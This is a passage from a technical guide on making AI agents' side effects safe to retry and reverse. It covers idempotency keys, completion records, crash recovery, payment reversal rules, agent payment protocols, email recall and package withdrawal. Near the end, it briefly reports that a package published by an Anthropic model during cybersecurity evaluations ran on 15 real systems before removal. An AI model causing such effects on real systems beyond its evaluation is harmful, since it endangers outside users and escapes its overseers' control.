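Stripe's two current interfaces show how much the details can vary, even within one company. Stripe's *API v2 overview* compares them:

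| | API v1 | API v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that can use a key | POST, which creates or changes something | POST and DELETE |
| Time during which a retry counts as a repeat | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Retry after a failed first attempt | Returns the stored error | Tries again and returns an updated response |

In v2, a repeated request also has to go to the same interface and come from the same account or test environment as the original. In v1, Stripe compares a retry's parameters with the original ones and returns an error if they differ, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Stripe stores a result only after it starts carrying out the request, so a program can correct an invalid request and send it again.

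A stored result doesn't always show whether a payment went through. If v1 returned a "500" error, which indicates a fault on Stripe's side, every retry gets the same error while Stripe retains the key, even though the payment may have succeeded. Stripe therefore tells developers to look up the payment, inspect the request in its online dashboard and use webhooks, which are automatic notifications of events. It also recommends attaching a local identifier to each new object. A runtime that had attached the trip's number could recognise the payment even if it never received Stripe's reference.

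Finding the payment confirms that the request went through, but not finding it may not mean that the request failed. The request could still be in transit, and lists in Stripe's v2 API can lag behind recent changes. The runtime should keep the outcome marked as unknown and check again later.

Keys also expire. After 24 hours, Stripe may delete a v1 key, and a request with that key then counts as new. Stripe advises developers to stop retrying at that point, with either the old key or a new one, and instead find out what happened. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing company Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. If someone stops an agent on Friday and an engineer resumes it on Monday, a retry that was safe on Friday could charge the client twice. The runtime should save the time of the first attempt with the key and refuse to retry once the provider's window has closed.

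### Completion records in RIFL

Lee and colleagues built RIFL, which lets data-centre storage systems remove duplicate calls. The calling program gives each call an identifier made from the program's number and a sequence number. When the server carries out the call, it saves a completion record containing the identifier and the result.

The server saves this record in the same atomic write as the change, so neither can exist without the other. If it changed the data first and wrote the record afterward, a crash between the two would make it carry out the retry as a new request. Only the provider can make this write atomic, because an agent's runtime can send a key to a hotel's server but can't control how the server stores it.

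When a call arrives, the server checks its identifier and responds in one of four ways:

- If the call is new, the server carries it out.
- If the server has already completed it, it returns the saved result.
- If the call is still running, the server ignores the repeat or replies that work is in progress.
- If the caller has already confirmed that it received the result, the server returns an error, since it may have deleted the record.

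Large storage systems move data between machines, so a retry may reach a different server than the original call did. RIFL therefore stores each completion record with the data it concerns and moves the two together.

Lee and colleagues rejected giving each record an expiry time because a program that lost its connection for longer than that could retry a completed call, and the server would carry it out again without anyone noticing. In RIFL, each program holds a lease that it must renew regularly. If the lease lapses, the server can delete the program's records, but it also refuses the program's retries. The program may still not know whether its call succeeded, but the system reports the uncertainty instead of repeating the operation. Stripe's v1 keys have the same weakness as expiring records, because safety after 24 hours depends on the customer not retrying.

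RIFL added 0.53 microseconds, or less than 4 percent, to a write that took 13.5 microseconds. Providers therefore have little reason to omit duplicate removal for the sake of speed, at least for calls from agents, which can take seconds.

### A hotel that refunds twice

Suppose the client cancels the trip after paying the hotel $300 in advance. The recovery program cancels the room, and the hotel keeps its $50 fee and refunds $250. The hotel's reply gets lost, so the program sends the cancellation again, and the hotel refunds another $250, bringing the total to $500 for a $300 room.

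A rule that refunds can't exceed the price would catch this mistake, but it would miss two refunds of $100. A key for the cancellation prevents both errors. It has to differ from the booking's key because booking and cancelling are separate operations. Stripe, for example, returns an error if a program reuses a key with a different endpoint, the address for a particular kind of request.

Providers can make both charges and reversals safe to repeat. *Idempotency* (2025), a page in payment company Checkout.com's documentation, lists refunds, voids and cancellations among the requests that accept idempotency keys. If the hotel doesn't accept these keys, the program should check the booking's status before it retries.

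### A car booked after its cancellation

Suppose the network delays the car request. The recovery program stops waiting and sends a cancellation, which arrives before the request. The rental company replies that it has no such booking, and the program records that there is nothing to cancel. The original request then arrives, and the company books a $120 car for a cancelled trip.

arc42 calls this a "timeout race" and gives the example of a charge that lands after its refund. An ordinary idempotency key on the booking doesn't prevent it, because the delayed request is the first copy the company has received.

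RIFL solves the same problem in transactions that span several servers. If a program seems to have crashed, a recovery server asks the others to abort the program's work, using the identifiers of the program's own requests. A server that hasn't yet received a request saves a record that it has agreed to abort it. If the request arrives later, the server finds this record and rejects the request.

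A rental company could offer the same protection by accepting and recording a cancellation for a key it hasn't seen. Developers can test this by delivering the cancellation before the booking, as arc42 recommends.

If the company supports ordinary keys but not this kind of cancellation, the recovery program can resend the original booking request with its original key. Whether the company booked the car earlier or just now, the reply contains a booking reference that the program can use to cancel. When the delayed copy arrives, the company treats it as a repeat. This method may book a car just to cancel it, which is reasonable if cancelling is free and the key is still valid. Otherwise, the program should keep checking for a late booking and hand the unknown outcome to a person.

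### A crash before the hotel's answer reaches the log

The recovery program can also crash after the hotel has cancelled the room but before the program has recorded the cancellation. Microsoft warns that Durable Functions, its software for long-running tasks, may run an activity again if a failure occurs after the activity finishes but before the system saves the result.

Changing the order of the writes can't close the gap, because the hotel's system and the runtime's log can't commit together. The key makes a repeat harmless, provided that the restarted program can find it:

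| Log entry for the hotel cancellation | What may have happened | What the restarted program does |
|---|---|---|
| None | It never sent the request | Logs a new key and the request, then sends it |
| Key and request, but no result | The request never left, failed or succeeded | Resends the same request with the same key, or checks the booking |
| Key, request and result | The hotel answered | Uses the recorded result and moves on |

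If the program creates a new key after the restart, the service won't recognize the retry as a repeat. Stripe's libraries can generate keys automatically when they retry, but Stripe tells developers to create and save their own if retries may continue after a restart. A program can also derive the key from something that survives the crash, such as a shopping cart's number or, in this case, the hotel reference combined with the word "cancel".

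### When the model rewrites the request

An ordinary program usually produces the same request after a restart, but a language model may word it differently. Suppose the agent first asks for "a compact car, airport pickup, Tuesday 10:00" and later for "a small car from the terminal at 10 a.m. on Tuesday". If the runtime computes the idempotency key from this text, the requests get different keys and the client gets two cars. If the runtime attaches the old key to the new wording, a provider with Stripe's rules rejects the request. The rejection prevents a second booking, but the agent still doesn't know whether the first one went through.

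Keys based on text can also merge requests that should stay separate. If two colleagues are travelling together and each needs a car, the agent may send two identical requests. Both requests then get the same key, so the company books only one car and returns the same confirmation twice.

The runtime should build the idempotency key from its own record of the task, such as "trip-481/car/1" for the first attempt at the car booking. It should save the exact request and resend it on a retry, rather than having the model regenerate it. If the agent chooses a different car, the runtime can use "trip-481/car/2", but only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed and isn't still running. Stripe sets the same condition for changing a request's parameters.

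Even a carefully chosen key doesn't help if the restarted agent changes its plan. It might book the client a train from the airport instead of a car. The train ticket is a new operation with its own key, so no provider will recognise it as a replacement for the car, and the client may pay for both. Numbering the steps wouldn't help, since the third step is now booking a train. A simple rule is to block new side effects in a task while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown. This can delay harmless work, but the runtime doesn't have to determine whether a train replaces a car.

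*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similarly cautious runtime. It records what it is about to do before it first contacts a provider, and it uses one identity for every phase of that operation. If a crash leaves the result uncertain, the runtime treats the outcome as unknown. It may look up the provider's receipt if the developer has set up a way to do so, but it can't assume that silence means failure, and it doesn't blindly resend the call. It can also flag the whole task as needing attention because of the unresolved call. Not resending is a sensible default because many tools ignore idempotency keys. Where the provider accepts them, retrying with the original key is safer and may spare a person the work of resolving the call.

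Another solution is to keep the agent from planning again. In one design from Microsoft, the model generates a structured plan from a list of permitted tools, and the runtime checks the plan and runs it as a workflow that can continue after a crash without a new plan. The tools still have to be idempotent, because a failure can cause a tool to run twice.

An agent that chooses its steps one at a time can get some of this benefit if the runtime saves each model reply before running any tool call in it. After a restart, the runtime reuses the saved reply. If it crashed before saving the reply, it can safely ask the model again, because it had not yet sent any of that reply's tool calls.

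### Where the proofs stop

Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021), in *Durable Functions*, proved that Microsoft's system can hide failures and repeated work within its own boundaries. In their model, worker programs carry out the steps, while a central store holds the state and the queued messages. A worker takes incoming messages $g_{\text{in}}$ and the current state $x_{\text{pre}}$, and computes a new state $x_{\text{post}}$ and outgoing messages $g_{\text{out}}$:

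$$(g_{\text{in}},\ x_{\text{pre}}) \rightarrow (x_{\text{post}},\ g_{\text{out}}).$$

The store accepts this result only if it still holds the same $g_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{pre}}$. If two workers run the same step, the first to commit removes those messages, so the store rejects the other's result. The theorem is that every run of this system, including those with crashed workers and repeated steps, matches some run of an ideal system in which nothing fails.

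The theorem's model leaves out calls to external services. Burckhardt and colleagues explain that outsiders can observe a duplicate external call, so including such calls would require a different guarantee. If two workers each sent the car request without a key, the store would accept one result and show one car, while the rental company might have booked two.

They also proved that the system can rebuild its state by replaying a log of events, provided the code directing the work is deterministic, meaning it makes the same choices each time. Developers therefore have to put nondeterministic operations into activities, whose results the system records. These operations include calls to a language model, which may make different choices each time.

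*Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) notes that the proof depends heavily on keeping all observable state in one store that the system can update atomically. The paper's system, KAR, drops this assumption and controls retries more precisely than Durable Functions, which may let several workers run the same step at once. This tighter control should reduce duplicate calls to outside services, but a provider's response can still get lost.

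Other systems offer "exactly once" with similar boundaries. *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) describes Styx, which is meant to spare programmers from writing retries and duplicate checks. The paper's example reserves a hotel and a flight, but both reservations are functions running inside Styx. *Fault-tolerant and Transactional Stateful Serverless Workflows (extended version)* (2020) presents Beldi, which logs each call's identifier and reuses it if the call must be repeated. Beldi guarantees exactly-once calls between functions that use its interface, but only at-least-once calls to any others.

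RIFL's guarantee also requires the calling program to keep its state. If an agent's runtime loses its log, it can't reuse the original identifiers, and even a provider with perfect completion records can't recognise its next request as a retry. Lee and colleagues conclude that a human has to make the final check, by looking for a reservation or an order in their history before trying again. They argue that the underlying systems should still complete each operation fully or not at all, because a person can easily see whether a booking exists but may not notice that an order is only partly filled.

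## Which payments can be taken back, and by whom

Whether a client gets her money back from a hotel depends on who has the power to reverse the payment. An idempotency key can keep the hotel from refunding her twice, but it can't make the hotel issue a refund. Devvret Rishi works for Rubrik, which sells software that rolls back agents' changes to files and databases. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, he warned that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo.

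Suppose the trip-booking agent has prepaid for the $300 room and the client then calls off the trip. The recovery program should cancel the room before trying to get the money back. Reversing a payment doesn't cancel a booking, so a client who only took back her money could still owe the hotel for the room.

### While the payer can still cancel

If the client has told her bank to pay the hotel on Friday, she can usually cancel the payment on Thursday. The US rule for such transfers comes from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* gives New York's version. A cancellation takes effect if the bank receives it early enough to have a reasonable opportunity to act on it before accepting the order. The payer's bank accepts an order by carrying it out.

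The order stands unless someone cancels it. Ending the agent's process doesn't revoke it, since under the same section even the sender's death revokes an order only if the bank knows of the death and has time to act. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must normally pass it too. If the operator withdraws the agent's banking credentials when stopping it, the recovery program may therefore be unable to cancel a transfer that is still pending.

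Card payments often have two stages. The client's bank sets the money aside (authorisation), and the merchant later collects it (capture). Before capture, the merchant can void the authorisation so that the client never pays, but the client normally can't void it herself. If the company that runs the agent is the merchant, its runtime can send the void, but if the hotel is the merchant, the runtime has to request the void from the hotel.

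### When the recipient has to agree

After capture, the client needs a refund, which the merchant sends under its own terms. Bank transfers have a more formal procedure. For euro transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) lets the payer's bank send a recall for only three reasons: a duplicate, a technical problem that caused a wrong transfer, or fraud. The bank has 10 banking days to send the recall for the first two reasons and 13 months for fraud.

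A client who has merely changed her mind can make a separate request, also within 13 months. Her bank must warn her that she may not get the money back, because the recipient decides whether to return it.

A recall is also only a request once the banks have settled the transfer. The recipient's bank has 15 banking days (about three weeks) to answer. National law and its contract with the recipient determine whether it can take the money from the account at once or needs permission first. It refuses if the account is closed or doesn't hold enough money, or if the recipient says no or doesn't reply. *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banks' standards body CFONB, notes that the procedure involves a lot of manual work.

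The payer's bank may send only one recall for each transfer, so a recovery program can't keep repeating the request until it succeeds. Developers should also check the current rules. Version 1.2 of the rulebook applies from 30 September 2026, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Customer-to-PSP Implementation Guidelines 2025 version 1.0*.

Instant payments leave almost no time to cancel. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, the recipient's bank must pay the recipient immediately after accepting the order, under eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022). CUInsight's *Fed finalizes rule to govern fund transfers over its FedNow Service* quotes the Federal Reserve's board on the "irrevocable, real-time nature of instant payments".

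The sending bank can still ask for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) direct it to ask within 60 calendar days, with no such limit in cases of fraud. The receiving bank can return all, part or none of the money. The recommended deadline for its first answer is midnight at the end of the next business day, but an investigation can take ten business days.

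The ACH network, which carries a large share of payroll and bill payments in the United States, allows a similar request. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, lets the sending bank ask for a payment's return for any reason. The receiving bank must answer within ten banking days but doesn't have to agree. If it agrees, the sending bank must cover any loss the receiving bank suffers as a result.

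### When a bank or network can reverse the payment

Some payments can be taken back without the recipient's consent. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* describes how a company can reverse an ACH payment that was a duplicate or had the wrong recipient, amount or date. The reversal must reach the other bank within five banking days of settlement. It must also be for the exact original amount, so a company can't use one to recover $250 of a $300 hotel payment and leave the hotel its $50 fee.

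A cancelled trip isn't among the permitted reasons for a reversal. If a company sends one anyway, the recipient's bank can return it, and the company may face a fine. Nacha can treat wilful or reckless misuse as an egregious violation if it involves at least 500 payments, or several that add up to $500,000. The heaviest penalty is up to $500,000 per occurrence and an order to suspend the company from sending payments. A developer who used reversals as the compensating action for every abandoned trip could reach 500 payments fairly quickly.

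European direct debits give consumers much more power to reverse payments. In a direct debit, the merchant collects money from the customer's account with her permission. The European Payments Council's *The SEPA direct debit schemes ensure complete consumer protection* (2010) describes a "no-questions-asked" refund right that lasts eight weeks, or thirteen months if the customer never authorised the debit. The customer's bank credits her immediately, and the merchant loses the money automatically, according to the payment company GoCardless.

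Card networks offer chargebacks, in which the client's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. Visa and Mastercard often allow about 120 days to file a dispute. The client needs a reason the network accepts, such as a fraudulent charge or a room the hotel never provided. A runtime shouldn't file a dispute just because the client has changed her mind. The hotel could contest it, and the payment processor will often charge the hotel a fee for the dispute.

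### When nobody can cancel it

Once the recipient's bank has accepted a transfer under Article 4A, it can agree to cancel the transfer only if it was sent without authority, or if a mistake made it a duplicate, too large, or payable to someone with no right to the money. The sender must normally cover the bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, even if the cancellation fails, so trying to cancel a $300 hotel payment could cost more than $300.

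FedNow's rules incorporate Article 4A. The Federal Reserve also treats transfers over Fedwire, its older service for large payments, as final once it has processed them. Transfers of cryptocurrency such as bitcoin have no intermediary bank that could cancel them. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it in a new transfer.

These grounds cover errors in a payment, but an agent's mistakes are often errors in a purchase. If the agent books a hotel in the wrong city, the booking is valid and the hotel is entitled to the $300, so the payment itself contains no mistake. If a retry sends the same transfer twice, the client's bank can ask for the second one back as a duplicate. But if a restarted agent rents a car from each of two companies, neither payment is a duplicate, and both companies are entitled to their money.

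| Payment | Time window | Whose consent is needed | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer not yet accepted (US) | Until the bank accepts it | Nobody's, if the bank can verify the request in time | Usually nothing |
| Card authorisation before capture | Until the merchant captures it | The merchant's | A hold on the client's card for a few days |
| Card refund after capture | Set by the merchant | The merchant's | Cancellation and processing fees, exchange-rate losses |
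| Euro transfer, error or fraud | 10 banking days; 13 months for fraud | The recipient's bank's, often the recipient's too | A possible bank fee |
| Euro transfer, any other reason | 13 months | The recipient's | A possible bank fee |
| FedNow payment | 60 calendar days to ask; no such limit for fraud | The receiving bank's | Any part the bank doesn't return |
| ACH payment, specified errors | 5 banking days after settlement | Nobody's in advance | A return or a fine if the reversal was improper |
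| European consumer direct debit | 8 weeks; 13 months if unauthorised | Nobody's | Any debt to the merchant |
| Card chargeback | Often about 120 days | The client's bank's, under network rules | A dispute fee for the merchant |
| US wire after the recipient's bank accepts it | None for a change of mind | The recipient's, who must send a new payment | The whole sum if the recipient refuses |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | None after confirmation | The recipient's, who must send a new payment | The whole sum if the recipient refuses; network fees |

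An operator largely determines which payments can be taken back when it decides which payment methods the agent may use. With a card or direct debit, the client may still be able to recover the money if the hotel refuses a refund. Money sent by wire or instant transfer is harder to recover, so it makes sense to hold the payment until the rest of the trip is ready. But merchants bear the cost of protecting the client, so some accept only final payments or offer a discount for them.

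### Why a refund doesn't erase the charge

A void stops a payment from completing. A refund is a second payment in the opposite direction, and both payments stay on the record. Under the European Payments Council's rulebook, if the recipient of a bank transfer chooses to give the money back, their bank must send a new transfer. On FedNow, too, a returned payment goes through the same processing steps as the original.

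A refund doesn't necessarily recover the cost of the original payment. Stripe, for example, keeps its processing fee when a merchant refunds a customer. Suppose the hotel's processor does the same and charges 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, or $9 on the $300 room. If the hotel keeps its $50 cancellation fee and refunds $250, it is left with $41. If it had promised free cancellation, it would lose $9, which helps explain why some merchants prefer to give store credit.

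Exchange rates can also change between the two payments. Let $a$ be the price in a foreign currency, $k$ the cancellation fee, $r_0$ the exchange rate at the time of payment and $r_1$ the rate at the refund. The client's loss in her own currency is

$$L = a r_0 - (a - k) r_1.$$

Suppose the room costs €300, the fee is €50, and the euro falls from $1.10 to $1.05 before the refund. The client paid $330 and gets back $262.50, so cancelling costs her $67.50. The fee accounts for $55 at the original rate, and the fall in the euro accounts for $12.50. If the euro had risen, she would have lost less. Her bank may also charge for converting the money each time.

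A delayed refund can matter more than a fee. If the client's card has a $1,000 limit, she may need the $300 she is waiting for to book another hotel. A runtime that records the refund as complete when the hotel promises it, instead of when the money arrives, would show the $300 as available before she can spend it.

The recipient may also have spent the money. A large hotel can pay a refund from its other income, but a private landlord may have withdrawn the $300 the same evening. In Europe, the landlord's bank then refuses the recall because the account doesn't hold enough. In New York, a bank that cancels a transfer it had accepted can recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows, and the attempt may end in a lawsuit.

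If the recovery program requests a refund and the client also disputes the charge with her bank, both may succeed, and she gets her money back twice. The euro recall procedure guards against this by letting the recipient's bank refuse if the money has already been returned. On other systems, the runtime should try one route and wait for the result before trying another.

### What the agent payment protocols control

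Since 2025, companies have published protocols that let an agent pay without giving it free use of a client's card. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, according to AP2's documentation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked mandates, signed records of permission. The Checkout Mandate fixes what the agent is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment for it. Each has a matching receipt.

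The payments company Eco describes the order of events when the client is present:

1. The agent assembles the two mandates, and the client signs them on a screen that the agent doesn't control.
2. The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to the company that holds her payment details, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
3. The agent gives this credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant.
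4. The merchant checks that the purchase matches its own record and starts the payment.

If someone stops the agent before the third step, the merchant has no credential and can't charge the client. Revoking the mandate at that point keeps a restarted agent from continuing with the old permission. Once the merchant has started the payment, neither stopping the agent nor revoking the mandate recalls the money, because a mandate is a permission to pay and withdrawing it can only prevent later payments. To get the money back, the client needs a void, a refund or one of the bank procedures.

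Some critics doubt that revocation works quickly enough even for later payments. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards network BIAN, argues that AP2 version 0.1 had no way to revoke a running agent's authority. Somebody had to remove the agent by hand from a list at every payment processor, and the agent could keep spending in the meantime. BIAN is promoting its own protocol, and its criticism concerns the earlier version of AP2. But the danger exists in any design where several companies hold copies of a permission, because the revocation has to reach all of them.

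The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a rival protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, limits each payment permission narrowly. In an example from the payment company Worldpay, the permission works once, for one merchant and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. If someone stops the agent before it uses the permission, the permission soon expires, even if nobody revokes it. A $300 hotel limit for the trip would also keep the agent from paying for a $900 suite, though not from booking the wrong dates.

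Adyen, another payment company, explains that an agent using ACP can cancel an active checkout session, which also releases any stock the merchant has reserved. The cut-off comes when the agent completes the session by submitting the payment token, which triggers the card authorisation. After that, the client depends on the merchant for a refund. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic commerce in production*, the merchant handles refunds and chargebacks because it took the payment directly from the customer.

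The merchant then notifies the agent's platform of the refund. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists refunds among the events these notifications cover, and the protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* distinguishes a refund to the original payment method from store credit. A runtime should record which one the client got. If she receives $250 of credit at a hotel in a city she no longer plans to visit, she may never be able to use it, even though the compensating action formally succeeded.

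In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what the client approved. PayPal says accountability should rest with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent. Good records should help a client whose agent bought something outside her instructions. They could also make it harder for a client to dispute a purchase she signed for and now regrets, which seems fair to the merchant. Merchants may come to expect such records, since the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has an extension that lets a business declare support for AP2 mandates.

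### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Share trades are even harder to take back because the price can move before anyone reverses them. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, produced over four million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function, unused for years, which responded to the same signal that now activated the new code. The old function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, the servers traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

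A trading firm can usually cancel an order until an exchange matches it with a buyer or seller. After that, the other party may already have resold the shares. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, but on the day of Knight Capital's trading error in August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange did so in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 percent. Knight had to honor the other trades and close out its positions in the market. It had ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

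Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. In saga terms, selling the unwanted shares was the compensating action, which corrected the number of shares but left the loss as residue.

One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. During the incident, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, and customer orders carrying the signal that activated it were still arriving, so the old function started trading on those servers as well. Going back to the previous version would have been safer if Knight had first stopped the incoming orders. According to the SEC, the firm lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident, and its technicians were looking for the cause while the servers continued to trade.

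## Messages, published material and calls to other companies' services

Knight Capital could at least correct its share positions by trading again. If an agent emails a client's medical history to the wrong hotel, no further email can make the staff forget it. There are four separate reasons why an operator may be unable to reverse an effect:

- Someone has learned something. Deleting a message removes the text, but its readers still know what it contained.
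- Someone has acted on it. If the client bought a theatre ticket because of her trip confirmation, cancelling the trip doesn't refund the ticket.
- Another company decides whether to reverse it. A hotel may agree to cancel a non-refundable room, but the runtime can't make it agree.
- A window has closed. The hotel would have cancelled for free until Monday, and it is now Tuesday.

These reasons call for different responses. A company that refuses a cancellation may agree to it if a person phones, and it may waive a deadline that has passed. Nobody can reverse what people have learned or done, so the operator can only correct the information or make up for the harm. More of these reasons apply as time passes. Ten seconds after an agent sends an email, the recipient probably hasn't opened it. By the next morning, she may have read it, forwarded it and rearranged her week.

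### Emails and chat messages

Internet mail has no recall mechanism. Under the protocol specified in *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), a server that accepts a message formally takes over responsibility for delivering it or reporting a failure, and the sending server has no command for asking for it back. Even if nobody has read the email yet, removing it depends on whoever runs the recipient's mail system, and most operators offer outsiders no way to request removal.

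The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail waits before sending an email, and that the "Undo" button works only during that wait. The wait is five seconds by default and 30 at most, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023), so an operator who notices a wrong email after 40 seconds can't stop it. The delay is a feature of the mail program, so an agent that sends through Gmail's programming interface probably doesn't get it. A gate in the runtime gives the same chance to cancel, and it can hold the email for as long as the task takes.

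Outlook's recall removes delivered messages, but normally only when the sender and recipient have Microsoft 365 work or school accounts in the same organisation. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) explains that Outlook sends a recall request, which the cloud service intercepts before deleting the original from the recipient's mailbox. If the mailbox is unavailable, the service keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Based on use by its own employees, Microsoft reports a success rate of over 90 percent, compared with 40 percent for the older version, which ran in the recipient's copy of Outlook.

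According to Microsoft's support page, recall doesn't work on messages that the recipient has already opened, but according to its 2023 announcement, it does unless an administrator has turned this off. Even when recall works on an opened message, it only removes the recipient's copy of text she has already read. Microsoft later found that some recipients were confused when a message they had read disappeared, and added an optional notice. Recall also doesn't delete copies that people have forwarded by hand, and a mailbox under a legal hold keeps the message for investigators. Time is rarely an obstacle, since Neowin reports a default recall window of 365 days.

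In August 2026, Microsoft began extending recall to other organisations. According to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), the feature is off by default and works only if the recipient's organisation has listed the sender's as trusted. A travel company could arrange this with a large corporate client before its agent sends anything, but it wouldn't help with a client who uses Gmail. For confidential email, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) recommends encryption that restricts who can open the message, which still protects the contents if the agent gets the address wrong.

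Chat messages are easier to delete because one company runs the whole service. According to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, members can delete their own messages if the workspace's owners and administrators allow it. However, some workspaces keep a record of edits and deletions, and deleted messages can still be retrieved there, according to Salesforce's Slack training. Under the default setting, deleted messages don't appear in exports. If two companies share a channel, Slack applies each company's retention settings to its own members' messages, so the agent's employer controls how long Slack keeps the agent's posts.

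WhatsApp lets people delete a message for everyone for up to two days, according to Which?, but leaves a note that the message was deleted, so the recipient may well ask what it said. Deletion makes sense for a message that should never have gone to that person. If the message contained a mistake, a reply correcting it is better, because someone who read the original may never notice that it was deleted.

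### Contracts an agent has accepted

An agent that books a room also makes a contract for its user. The main US law on such contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The term covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so it includes simple ordering software as well as language models. New York has its own law. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

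The official comments on UETA treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. They anticipate that programs might one day act autonomously, and suggest that courts could then adapt the definition of an electronic agent. It is unclear how courts would treat a language model that accepted a contract against its instructions. The safe assumption is that a hotel can hold the client to an ordinary acceptance it received.

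Stopping an agent doesn't withdraw the offers it has already made. If an agent emails a venue offering $2,000 for a meeting room and someone stops it before the venue replies, the venue could still accept the next morning. Under general US contract law, a party can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so the runtime should list open offers at shutdown and withdraw any that the user no longer wants. After the venue accepts, whether the user can cancel depends on the contract's terms or the venue's consent.

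Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a narrow right to withdraw from a transaction made in error. Suppose the client herself types "10 nights" instead of "1 night" on a hotel's automated booking page. She can avoid the booking only if the page gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also promptly tell the hotel of the error and that she didn't intend to be bound, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have benefited from it. A page that asks her to review the booking before she confirms it generally rules out this right.

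The right probably doesn't apply if her agent makes the same mistake. The Act refers to an error that an individual makes in dealing with another party's program, and here two programs dealt with each other. The client would have to rely on the hotel's terms or the general law of mistake.

Another rule in section 10, which may be more useful to operators, covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits a record to the other. If the parties have agreed on a procedure to detect such errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, a travel company and a hotel could agree that the hotel will repeat back the dates and number of rooms before confirming a booking. If a transmission fault turned one room into 11 and the hotel had skipped this step, the travel company could refuse the extra rooms.

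### Published packages and leaked keys

Coding agents can publish packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers' software often downloads automatically. npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, lets an owner withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner. Nobody can reuse the withdrawn version's number.

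These limits protect people who already rely on what was published. In 2016, a programmer withdrew *left-pad*, a package of 11 lines, and software projects around the world that depended on it failed to build. Withdrawing a package that others use can do more harm than the original mistake. An owner who can't withdraw a package can still deprecate it, which leaves it available but shows a warning to anyone who installs it.

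PyPI, the registry for Python, has traditionally let owners delete a release at any time, although nobody can reuse a deleted file's name. A 2024 proposal, PEP 763, would restrict most deletions to the first 72 hours, so developers should check whether it has taken effect. PyPI also allows "yanking", which makes installers skip a release unless a project specifies that exact version. This keeps new users away from a faulty release without breaking the projects that already rely on it.

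None of these measures removes copies that people have already downloaded. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that a package published by one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before PyPI removed it. Companies and mirror sites also keep their own copies of packages, and the publisher often has no list of those copies.

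Leaked credentials need a different response. Suppose an agent uploads a settings file containing the company's database password to a public code repository. Deleting the file from the latest version leaves it in the repository's history. Even if the company rewrites the history, anyone who copied the repository still has the password, and some people run programs that search new public code for leaked passwords. GitHub therefore advises developers to revoke or replace a leaked secret first and clean up the repository afterward.

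Replacing a leaked password works because the old one no longer opens anything, even if strangers still know it. The company then has to check its access logs for the period before the replacement, since a new password doesn't recover data that someone has already taken.

### Calls to other companies' services

A service may offer both soft deletion, which hides an item but allows it to be restored, and permanent deletion, which can't be reversed. Gmail's API has a call for each. An operator can give an agent permission to move emails to the trash but not to delete them permanently, which leaves the agent almost as useful. Items in the trash may be restorable only for a limited time. Google Drive, for example, permanently deletes files after 30 days in the trash.

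A restored item may also be incomplete. GitHub can usually restore a repository within 90 days of its deletion, but without its team permissions. If an agent deleted a company's repository and someone restored it the same afternoon, an administrator would still have to give each team access again.

The law sometimes requires the other company to reverse a purchase. European Union consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent bought the client a suitcase, she could send it back. The right doesn't cover flights, or hotel rooms and rental cars for specific dates, so whether she can cancel those depends on each company's terms.

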